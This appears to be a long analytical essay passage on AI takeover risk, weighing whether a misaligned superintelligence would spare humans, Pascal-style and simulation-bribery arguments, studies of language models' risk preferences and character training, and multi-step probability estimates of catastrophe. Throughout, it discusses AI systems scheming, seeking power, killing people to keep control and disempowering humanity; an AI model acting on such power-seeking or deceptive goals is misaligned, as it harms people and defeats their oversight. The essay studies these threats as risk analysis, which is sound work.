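The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He could make only about 2.2 billion such gifts before running out of money, and he could spend $77 on far more than 2.2 billion things. People couldn't rely on buying the sunlight either, because a superintelligence could probably use it to produce more of what it wants than people could offer in exchange. Similarly, horses could still work after cars arrived, but feeding them wasn't always profitable.

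Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone. It doesn't answer Christiano, who thinks the AI might want to spare people, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to. Yudkowsky expects an AI with a hundred messy preferences to have at least one that more energy would always satisfy a little better, so it would want to use the whole Sun. But that AI could also prefer to keep people alive, and the outcome would then depend on whether this preference is strong enough for it to give up the sunlight they need.

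A trillionth of the Sun's output is not enough to spare humans, because Earth receives about 450 times that much sunlight. The argument that a trillionth of an AI's resources would be enough therefore depends on how many stars the AI has.

| Stars like the Sun | Share needed for Earth's sunlight | What a trillionth of the total would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2% of Earth's sunlight |
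| 450 | 10⁻¹² | All of Earth's sunlight |
| 100 billion (roughly a galaxy) | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | About 220 million times Earth's sunlight |

The AI would have the Sun long before it had 450 other stars. To leave the gap early enough, it would have to count on the resources it expected to gain later and be willing to give up some while it still had relatively few.

An AI with a very small concern for humans could also keep them alive with fewer resources. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts would power every human body, at about 100 watts each. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380,000 gigawatts, over 470 times as much. That could support everyone in shelters, though the forests and oceans outside might be gone.

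### The price of waiting

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that an AI that spared people would lose mainly time, which may matter more than any sunlight it gave up. Fast industrial growth could boil the oceans, so the AI would have to slow down while it moved people into shelters, or do more of its building in space. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies would move permanently out of its reach during the delay.

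Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay an AI by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. On the less generous assumption that a full year's delay would lose exactly a billionth, a month would lose about 83 trillionths, and an AI willing to give up one trillionth would wait only about nine hours. Having more resources wouldn't let it wait longer, because the delay takes away a fraction of its whole future. Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people, so a concern of one trillionth is at the bottom of his range. He is more confident that people could survive if the concern were a billionth.

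These figures assume a patient AI. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it got by about 0.08%, or more than 800 million trillionths. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI might be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people.

### What does a weight of a trillionth buy?

So far, a weight of a trillionth has meant that the AI will spend a trillionth of its resources on people. That depends on how the AI combines its preferences. Let *w* be the weight it gives to people, with the rest going to paperclips, and let *s* be the share of its resources that it spends on people. Consider three AIs that all have a *w* of one trillionth:

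- One adds up resources, so its total value is (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*) + *ws*. Spending on paperclips always adds about a trillion times as much value as the same spending on people, so it spends nothing on people.
- Another has steeply diminishing returns, and its total value is (1 − *w*) log(1 − *s*) + *w* log *s*. It does best when *s* equals *w*, so it spends exactly a trillionth on people.
- The last cares only whether people survive, which costs some share *c* of its resources. It spares them if *w* is greater than about *c*, and otherwise it spends nothing on them.

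A critic of Greenblatt's notes made a similar point with fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than fill 1% of the pantry with apples. Likewise, an AI might slightly prefer a universe with people in it but still not give up a galaxy for them, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of what the AI could reach.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up such a fraction even after learning how much one could do with it. People often seem to care in this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This is a reasonable definition of caring, but saying that an AI cares in this way is a stronger claim than saying that people appear somewhere in its preferences. The evidence that AIs will be kind has to support the stronger claim.

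Yudkowsky and Soares also argue on their book's website that an AI with a small concern for people would not just set aside a small share of its resources for them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* grants for the sake of argument that an AI might pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" as one among millions or billions. The AI's other preferences would probably distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might still remove its most agonizing parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might alter them too. Even an AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

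The website lists other ways a small concern could go wrong. The AI might value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might turn people into computer programs and let the first one to gain control of their simulated world rule it permanently as a dictator.

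Yudkowsky and Soares call these examples, not predictions. The examples show that an AI could care about people in many ways that would be bad for them, but we can't get a probability by counting the ways, just as we couldn't by counting possible goals. An AI that learned from human writing has seen many descriptions of what people mean by leaving somebody alone, though it could understand them all without caring. People would also survive in some of the examples, including the bad future in which they are stuck with the values of the 2020s.

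### Does the concern exist, and is it enough?

To estimate how likely a small concern is to save people, we have to multiply two probabilities:

chance that a small concern saves people = chance that it exists × chance that it is enough if it exists.

Greenblatt gives rough guesses for both, assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about 80% likely that this would be enough to prevent mass death from industrial growth. Multiplying these gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He allows that the motivation could fail because the AIs might be impatient, might be locked in a race with each other, or might never get around to such a minor priority.

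Greenblatt's 85% includes reasons other than kindness for an AI to keep people alive, such as expecting to meet aliens who would trade for them or suspecting that it is in a simulation. He puts the chance that the AI would be slightly kind in the necessary way at a little over 50%. If 50% replaces the 85% and the second probability stays at 80%, their product is only 40%.

One commenter on his notes found the reasoning sensible but put the total at only 10% to 15% instead of 85%, with just 1% for an AI caring about people because of its training. The commenter argued that an AI whose developers had managed to give it real concern for people probably wouldn't have taken over. This warning is fair because the probability has to be estimated for AIs that do take over, and a takeover is evidence that training went badly. But Christiano has pointed out that evolution made people somewhat kind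 without being directed at kindness, so developers could fail at most of what they intended and still produce an AI that is a little kind.

The estimate can be low because either probability is low. Someone could agree with Greenblatt that some concern is 85% likely, but follow Soares and give it only a 5% chance of being the right kind, for a result of about 4%. Evidence that AIs are often kind would barely change this person's estimate, but it might change the commenter's.

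### Killing people on the way to power

Christiano isn't optimistic about a takeover. He gives it roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thinks indifference is a less likely cause than any of three others:

- AIs fighting each other might take resources from people or wreck the environment, because getting ahead by a few days could decide who won.
- AIs too weak to take control safely might kill people to carry out a threat or to stop them from fighting back.
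- AIs might want something that conflicts with people's survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre, or might simply dislike people.

A concern of a trillionth would do little to prevent any of these. Suppose killing people raised an AI's chance of keeping power by one in a million. If the AI valued power in proportion to what it could do with it, that advantage would be worth a million times the trillionth it was willing to give up for people. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could make people harmless using very few resources, so the worst danger would come earlier, while people could still interfere.

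Greenblatt gets similar totals by adding up the causes. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all living people to die and gives extinction a 25% chance. He describes these as low-effort estimates on a very speculative topic. He also thinks that whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90% shouldn't usually affect what people do, because a takeover would be a disaster for humanity's future either way. Christiano similarly considers a 50% chance of death practically as alarming as a 95% chance.

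Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), thinks that Greenblatt overestimates the probability that a takeover kills a large fraction of people and spares the rest. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, and would either stop the AI early or give it a strong reason to exterminate them. An AI would need to care enough about humans to choose a bloodless but less efficient way of taking power, yet too little to avoid killing billions by accident, and Levin considers that a narrow range. He compares it to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a small minority kill an intermediate share of the passengers.

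Levin considers three outcomes. He gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives, living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. We can roughly reproduce this figure by assuming that half of people die in the second outcome and that every takeover leads to one of the first two: (29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%. The second assumption leaves out any takeover in which hardly anyone dies. Greenblatt thinks such takeovers are possible, partly because an AI might need human allies for a while, and killing people would make allies harder to keep.

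## Must a rational AI act on goals that only might matter?

An AI with no concern for people could still treat them differently because it suspected that some unknown outcome was infinitely valuable, or that somebody was watching it inside a simulation. According to several arguments, any rational AI would have to act on such suspicions, whatever goal training had given it. These arguments multiply the AI's own small credence by enormous stakes, much as Pascal's mugger does.

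### Infinite value

An outcome's utility is a number for how much an agent values it. The forum post *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* reaches its title's conclusion in a few steps:

1. If some outcome has infinite utility, a rational agent will do whatever might lead to it, however improbable it is.
2. Nobody can rule out that such an outcome exists, so its probability is above zero.
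3. So an AI that thinks of this will seek power in order to reach such an outcome, whatever goal it started with.

The author cites Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to support the second step, arguing that some truths may be unknowable. Commenters replied that those words have a technical meaning in the theorems, and that "infinite utility" might be meaningless, like the result of dividing by zero. When the author asked them to prove it, one commenter compared him to a wrestler who lies flat on the mat and insists he hasn't lost because he can still move his little finger.

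Even if the credence is above zero, it matters whose utility is infinite. Suppose the factory system values the staples it makes today, up to 1,000, and nothing else. No outcome can be worth more to it than 1,000 staples. If the author means that some outcome is infinitely good objectively, whatever anyone wants, the system could be certain of that and still carry on making staples. Believing that something might be valuable changes what an agent does only if the agent already cares about that kind of value.

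Now suppose an AI does care about objective value, without limit. Its calculations stop working. A commenter imagines an action with a 99% chance of an infinitely good result and a 0.001% chance of an infinitely bad one. Its expected value is

0.99 × ∞ + 0.00001 × (−∞) = ∞ − ∞,

which is undefined. Leaving out the bad infinities doesn't help much. Any action with some chance of an infinitely good result then has the same infinite expected value, whether that chance is 99% or one in a billion. Making staples has some such chance too, since somebody might one day put the factory to better use, so expected value gives the AI no reason to prefer seizing power.

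A defender could add a rule that the AI should pick whichever action makes an infinitely good result most probable, and power might well help with that. But the argument was supposed to apply to every rational agent, and with this rule it applies only to those that follow the rule and expect power to raise the chance of infinite good more than the chance of infinite harm.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Beckstead and Thomas describes a "reckless" agent, which would swap many certain years of good life for a minute chance of a large enough number of years. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such agents obsess over infinities. An agent with bounded utility, meaning utility that stays within fixed limits, doesn't have this problem. If its utility always lies between 0 and 1, a one-in-a-billion chance of the best possible outcome can add at most a billionth, so a certain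 gain of a millionth is worth at least a thousand times as much. An agent could also choose the action with the best median result, which a remote possibility hardly affects. Either kind of agent could be extremely capable.

People have also argued that an agent that doesn't know its goal should gather power, to be ready for any goal it might turn out to have. But wanting to be ready is already a preference. Gathering power would also work against some goals, such as using as few resources as possible.

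### A million paperclips and one more check

Bostrom has an argument that needs no infinities. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for what happens when an AI turns a large part of the world into equipment for a goal that seemed to need very little. The legal scholar John Danaher sets out the case in an article for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology. It goes roughly like this:

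1. An AI wants only to make a million paperclips.
2. Its senses and memory are fallible, so it can never be certain that it has succeeded.
3. Making more paperclips, or building better machines for counting them, reduces its doubt.
4. It wants nothing else, so reducing its doubt is always better than stopping.

The AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips kept checking its count for the same reason. The second step soundly applies Cromwell's rule to the AI's own success. The fourth step holds only if more work has no downside for the AI.

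Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if it has made the million and 0 if it hasn't. When it finishes, it has a 1% credence that it has fallen short. Each check, along with any repairs, removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check is therefore worth 0.009, the next 0.0009, and so on. If we subtract a cost *c* from its utility for every check, the AI stops as soon as

0.9 × remaining doubt < *c*.

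| Cost of each check | Checks before it stops | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0000000001 | 8 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0 | It never stops | Always shrinking |

The last row shows that bounded utility isn't enough by itself. All the checks together can never be worth more than 0.01, but a check is always worth making if the AI loses nothing by making it. Almost any loss is enough to stop the AI, though. Making the loss per check a million times smaller leads to only six more checks.

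However, the resources a check uses have to count in the AI's own utility. The managers care about the electricity bill, but the AI won't unless training made it care. If it counts only electricity, it may still choose a check that uses little power and a great deal of other people's land. In *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter argued that a sensibly designed mind would penalize gathering information and settle for what is good enough, as people do. Another replied that people are like that because natural selection made them messy, and that a designer could give a machine a single goal and have it work well. The second commenter is right about what a designer could do, but we can't infer from that what training will produce.

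We might instead tell the AI to stop once it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom answers that the AI might get to 95% in a way people would not find natural. An AI with only this goal has no preference between a plan that uses one factory and a plan that uses a continent, but that indifference is no reason to expect it to use the continent. To call that likely, we would have to count plans, which runs into the same trouble as counting goals. Danaher admits he doesn't know what to make of Bostrom's answer, because it is so hard to say which far-fetched possibilities become probable once an AI is very advanced.

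Bounded utility also limits what the AI should risk. Suppose its goal is for a million paperclips to go on existing, and it sees only a 1 in 10 billion chance that they are not safe where they are. Control of the world is then worth at most a ten-billionth as much to it as the paperclips are. If trying to take control had even a one-in-a-million chance of provoking people into melting the paperclips down, its expected loss would be at least 10,000 times its expected gain. Infrastructure profusion is therefore much more plausible for an AI that already has the world safely under its control than for one that would have to fight for it.

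### The realist's wager

Some philosophers believe in objective values, by which they mean facts about what matters that don't depend on anyone's attitudes and aren't just facts about the natural world. Others doubt that there are any, but think we should act as if there were. Their argument, the realist's wager, is:

1. Either there are objective values or nothing matters.
2. If nothing matters, a bad choice does no harm that matters.
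3. So we should choose as if there were objective values, even if that is very unlikely.

According to Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Yudkowsky held a version of this view about superintelligence in 1997. If the wager worked on machines, an AI built to make paperclips that had a 1% credence in objective values would pursue those values instead of making paperclips.

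In *Against the normative realist's wager*, Carlsmith tests the wager with a thought experiment. Suppose your credence in objective values is 1%. An angel who knows the truth offers you a deal. If there are objective values, she will give you $100. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. By the wager's reasoning, the deal is worth a dollar (1% of $100) and has no downside that matters, so you should accept. Carlsmith thinks you should refuse, and that people who find the wager attractive should consider whether they would take such bets.

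One weakness is in the first step. Perhaps things would matter in a purely natural world too, because creatures in it love and suffer. Let *r* be your credence in objective values and *n* your credence that things matter without them. Martha now offers you two buttons. The red one saves one life if there are objective values, and the blue one saves *N* lives if there aren't. If all you care about is how much your choice is expected to matter, the buttons are equally good when

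*r* × 1 = *n* × *N*, or *N* = *r*/*n*.

With *r* at 10% and *n* at 1%, *N* is 10, so you would prefer a 10% chance of saving one life to a 90% chance of saving nine. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if *N* were somewhat less than 1. As *n* approaches zero, *N* grows without limit. In the wager, the small credence *r* decides everything only because *n*, which is also small, is treated as exactly zero.

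Some people add that things would matter more if there were objective values. If things mattered ten times as much, *N* would rise to 100. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to any theory on which things would matter more still. Carlsmith imagines a spaghetti monster whose commands, if it existed, would matter unimaginably more than any ordinary objective value. The writer at Reducing Suffering has a similar parody, in which we should pray to an all-good square circle in case that does more good than anything else could. A square circle is a contradiction, so we can safely give it a credence of zero, but it is much harder to show that objective values are contradictory.

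Carlsmith's other objection is that people can care about things even if nothing matters. If there are no facts about what matters, then no fact requires you to care about burning children or to be indifferent to them. He illustrates this with three tribes that build the same kind of temple. One tribe believes that the god Galumph floats above its temples, and another believes that Galumph is the temples. The third has stopped believing in Galumph but still loves its temples. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to a temple in each of the believing tribes and to burn all thousand of the unbelievers' temples. If the tribes decide only by what protects Galumph, they will accept, since the unbelievers can't claim that Galumph would be hurt. The unbelievers can reasonably object to deciding that way, because they love their temples without believing in Galumph.

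This second objection is the important one for AI. A paperclip maker is like the unbelieving tribe, because it works towards paperclips without needing to think that they matter. Some defenders of the wager say that without objective values they couldn't work out what to aim for, but the paperclip maker already has an aim. The wager could determine what an AI does if developers had trained it to do whatever objectively matters. If that AI thought objective values were unlikely, it might accept deals like Martha's with other people's lives, so this would be a dangerous goal to give it.

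### Sparing people in case it's a test

An argument that appeals to what an AI already wants has a better chance. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines a future in which people have built a superintelligence that shares their aims and have spread across much of the universe. He proposes that they use a little of their wealth to simulate many civilizations that are about to build powerful AI. If a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world but leaves people alone, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it 10 real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it can expect at most a server to run on.

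A misaligned AI that took over the real world wouldn't know that the world was real. Let *s* be its credence that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose it values planets in proportion to their number. Sparing people loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated, so it does better by sparing them when

10 × *s* > 1 − *s*,

which means when *s* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. With a bigger prize, a smaller credence is enough. An AI with a credence of 1% would want more than 99 planets.

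Matolcsi thinks the credence could be high, because simulated takeovers could greatly outnumber real ones. Let *a* be the share of civilizations like ours that succeed in building a safe superintelligence. Each of these runs *K* simulations and offers *R* planets in each. Every other civilization loses control to a misaligned AI. If an AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the AIs in this position, it does better by sparing people when

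*a* × *K* × *R* > 1 − *a*.

A successful civilization would have to give away at most *K* × *R*. If 1% of civilizations succeed, any total over 99 planets is enough, whether they offer one large prize or many small ones.

Soares doubts that the share is anywhere near 1%. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, he points out that a 20% credence in success doesn't mean that 20% of the possible futures from here turn out well. The result may be almost settled already, even though we don't know which way. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, *a* is 1 in 2⁷⁵ and the survivors would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets. Soares thinks that even everything they had would then hardly be enough to secure a single star for the losers. Matolcsi answers that we should count all civilizations roughly like ours, including those whose histories diverged from ours 200 years ago, and he doesn't believe that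 so few of them succeed.

The survivors might not keep Matolcsi's promise, since they would be giving up ten planets to save one in a world they will never see. Commenters pointed out that people today can't bind their descendants, or even themselves a million years from now. One compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Another replied that the AI won't know whether people will keep the promise, so it will put the chance at 50%. Not knowing is a poor reason for choosing 50%, as we saw with the principle of indifference. But the exact figure isn't crucial, because halving the chance that people keep the promise only doubles the reward they need to offer.

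A bigger problem is that other simulators might reward an AI for killing people, or for something unrelated to people. The AI should spare people only if the simulators who would reward that outweigh those who would reward killing them. Matolcsi accepts that there may be too many possible simulators for the AI to guess what they want, but he thinks the descendants of people like us are the most obvious candidates. Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness. Matolcsi's proposal is partly meant to provide a reason, since an AI could read it and learn that some people intend to reward kindness.

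The AI also has to want the reward. An AI that cares only about paperclips in the world it can see would gain nothing from planets outside it. An AI that mainly wants to survive would give up very little by sparing people, and might gain a lot. Matolcsi admits that an AI might refuse to take simulations seriously, and that one in a hurry to seize power might kill a great many people first. He still considers his argument a strong case against putting the probability that AI will kill literally everyone above 80%. The argument gives an AI a reason to spare people that doesn't depend on kindness, but whether the AI would act on it depends on how it treats probabilities it can't check.

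### Do trained models maximise expected value?

Researchers have started testing how language models choose between gambles, mostly with imaginary money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the choices of nine models largely followed expected value. But when a gamble and a certain payment had the same expected value, eight of the models usually chose the certain payment, taking the gamble in only 11% to 38% of cases. The ninth, GPT-4o-mini, took the gamble in 57%. Prospect theory, a theory of human choice in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities, best fit the choices of eight of the nine models. Unlike people in that theory, the models gave losses only slightly more weight than gains, if at all.

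*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that a model's appetite for risk also depended on how the scenario and the choices were described. The author tested five models in a range of scenarios, and again with the scenarios reduced to pure mathematics. The author suspects that models pick up this sensitivity to wording from human language. No single theory fits every model. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), neither expected utility nor a version of prospect theory captured how the small model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct ranked gambles with three outcomes.

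The closest thing to a test with tiny probabilities is the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8, ...), so the total is infinite, but people will usually pay only a few dollars to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. They asked each model 30 times with some randomness in its answers and 10 times with the randomness set to zero. With randomness, 26 models gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. Without it, 25 did, and the median was $20.

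Someone who ignored everything after the tenth flip, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, would pay exactly $10. The models probably didn't reason like this. Huang and colleagues also offered them a version that stopped after 20 flips, with an expected value of $21. Most models bid that amount, although this version can never pay more than the original. Neither an agent that consistently maximised expected value nor one that consistently ignored small probabilities would behave like this. The models may have learned that small numbers are the usual answer to the famous question, and calculated the expected value when it was finite. The instructions, which gave 10, 20 and 100 as example answers, may also have influenced them.

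Developers may be able to choose how an AI treats risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, build on a proposal by Thornley and MacAskill to make AIs cautious about resources, so that even a misaligned one would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. They use the formula

utility = −e^(−0.01*x*),

where *x* is the number of dollars gained. This utility gets closer and closer to zero as *x* grows, but never reaches it. An agent that follows the formula values a coin flip for $100 at about $38. It values a 1-in-1,000 chance of any prize, however large, at no more than about 10 cents, so neither Pascal's mugger nor an infinite reward could tempt it.

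Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a character with this attitude, then trained four models to answer open-ended questions as they would if given the description. The training included no menus of numbered options with stated probabilities. When the test format changed, the best versions of the two Qwen models matched the formula's choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. Character training had no such advantage with the two Gemma models, and the larger one became too cautious about gambles that were close to even. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

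Few of these results are about very small probabilities. In one test question, a model has $70,000 and can choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, losing everything if the gamble fails. An expected-value maximiser would choose the bigger prize, but the formula ranks the smaller one higher because ruin is less likely.

The formula puts no limit on how bad a loss can be, so it gives small probabilities of loss more weight than expected value does. Losing $70,000 has a utility of −e⁷⁰⁰, or about −10³⁰⁴. An agent that followed the formula literally would pay more than $900 to remove a 1-in-10³⁰⁰ chance of that loss. One of the character descriptions also includes a promise never to give up a plainly good bet just to avoid a tiny chance of loss. That rule is sensible, but a model can't follow both it and the formula when the possible loss is $70,000.

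## How probable are dangerous goals, and how are the estimates made?

People who put a number on the danger from AI usually split it into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Carlsmith (2021) did this for a catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.

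| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
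| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. For instance, the 40% in the fifth row assumes that a trillion dollars of damage has already occurred. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

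The third premise depends most directly on how training works. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power in any situation, since developers select systems by their behaviour and don't directly control their goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought intensive training against visible power-seeking might achieve a good deal. He also expected ordinary testing to catch many problems before deployment. He didn't find it obvious that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would lead to the loss of everything.

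In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Moderate changes to a few premises are enough to double it, since raising the third, fourth and fifth credences to 50%, 75% and 55% gives a product of 10.2%. In 2021 he had also tried optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises, which gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The 5% therefore summarizes a set of judgements, and its precision comes only from multiplying them.

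### Goals and outcomes

The 5% is a credence in an outcome, and the table implies a higher credence in dangerous goals. Carlsmith's first four credences imply a 13.5% chance that deployed systems will have goals bad enough to make them seek power on a very damaging scale. The chance is 26% (40% × 65%) if we assume that people can build the relevant systems and have strong reasons to. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument similarly into separate claims that some systems will have misaligned goals, that they will seek power, and that they will succeed in disempowering people.

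Carlsmith's later figure of about 25% for scheming, from 2023, is more directly about goals. It assumes that developers have already used roughly today's methods to train a system capable of scheming, so it leaves out whether anyone will build one. It also leaves out whether a schemer would succeed. We can't multiply the table's figures by it, because the third premise already covers deception, along with cases where a company deploys a system it knows to be risky.

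The probability of a dangerous goal also depends on how bad a goal must be to count as dangerous. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values differ, so an AI's values could differ somewhat from any one person's without being worse than other people's. Nobody knows how much difference is safe. She suspects that AI will learn human values about as well as it learned human faces. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that lacked only the love of novelty might be a disaster, but an error that large would be like leaving the nose out of a face, which image generators hardly ever do. Grace's comparison is a good reason to doubt that small errors are usually fatal, though, as she says, it isn't a reason to worry less about schemers.

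She also questions whether useful systems will pursue goals as relentlessly as the standard argument assumes. A system might try to make Walmart profitable the way a good manager would, with plans and forecasts, and never consider taking over the world. Someone who finds this likely should lower Carlsmith's second or fourth credence, even if they think developers will be bad at choosing goals.

### Multiplying many steps

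Critics of AI risk use the same method to get lower figures. Yudkowsky thinks the method is prone to an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) describes his example, the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, and (1/2)⁶ is about 1.6%. But a candidate who has passed five stages is evidently popular, so his chance of passing the sixth should be well above 50%. If the chances for the six stages were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the product would be about 14%.

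The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and arrived at 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment, and if it doesn't, a 70% chance that better methods succeed. If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that people see alarming behaviour and shut the AI down, and finally a 20% chance that it can't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five safeguards fail is

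90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% ≈ 2.6%.

Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He quotes Yudkowsky's account of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people don't change their minds enough as they imagine passing each stage, and overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. Bentham's Bulldog said he had avoided the fallacy because each of his figures assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed.

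Bentham's Bulldog argues that even if reinforcement learning has failed, better methods would probably work. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog didn't take the assumption of failure seriously enough, since one of the reasons he gives is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning.

To estimate how much this matters, suppose, with invented figures, that aligning AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that any one approach works 95% of the time if it is easy and 45% if it is hard. Before anyone tries, each approach has a 70% chance of working, which matches Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. If the first approach fails, the problem is probably hard (about 92%), and the chance that the second works drops to about 49%. Using that lower chance for the second approach raises his total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

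Harms also objects to the 60% chance of a shutdown. A shutdown requires that the AI do something frightening and that people notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, all five happen only 33% of the time. With this change too, the total is 7.4%. But Harms is himself multiplying five middling numbers, which makes a shutdown look unlikely in the same way that Bentham's Bulldog made a catastrophe look unlikely.

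These corrections nearly triple the estimate but still leave it far from certainty. If somebody builds superintelligence, the other four safeguards would each need about a 97% chance of failing for the total to reach 90%. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't justify figures that high, though Yudkowsky and Soares may have good reasons for them.

Overlooked routes to catastrophe could add to the probability. Bentham's Bulldog gives a separate 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, which would bring his total to about 10%. Harms counts such cases in favour of the book's thesis that everyone will die. But they don't bear on AI's goals, since a system that helps a terrorist make a virus may be doing just what its user wants. Another route Harms describes does concern goals, because a single power-hungry system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon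 even if nearly every other system were safe. An argument whose steps describe what AI systems are usually like could easily miss this route.

Carlsmith tried to check his estimate for this kind of error. He rewrote his six premises as three, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If the number of premises had been lowering his estimate, the shorter version should have given a noticeably higher one. He considered this a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also warned that an argument with few premises can hide how many separate things have to happen.

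### The same mistake in the other direction

Failing to update can also make a disaster look too likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. The chance of disaster over the century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or nothing. The chance of surviving the first year is still 99%, but each year that people survive is evidence that there is no risk, and the chance of disaster over the century is only about 43%.

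Listing routes to disaster can mislead in a similar way, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Suppose somebody lists 20 ways for AI to go wrong, each with a 5% chance. Adding the chances gives 100%. If the 20 ways are independent, the chance of at least one happening is 64%. If they would all result from the same failure in training, and would happen together or not at all, the chance is 5%. Anyone who argues that there are many ways to fail therefore needs to explain how separate those ways are.

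### Estimates of different things

Much of the gap between Bentham's Bulldog's estimate and Yudkowsky's exists because they are answering different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die *if* somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Yudkowsky prefers not to give a probability, but Harms guesses that Yudkowsky's would be about 99% for an existential catastrophe if someone built a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment. We can put roughly the same conditions on Bentham's Bulldog's estimate by removing his safeguards one at a time.

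| Assumptions | Bentham's Bulldog's implied estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Somebody builds superintelligence | 2.9% |
| ... and no better alignment method works | 9.6% |
| ... and nobody shuts it down after a warning | 24% |

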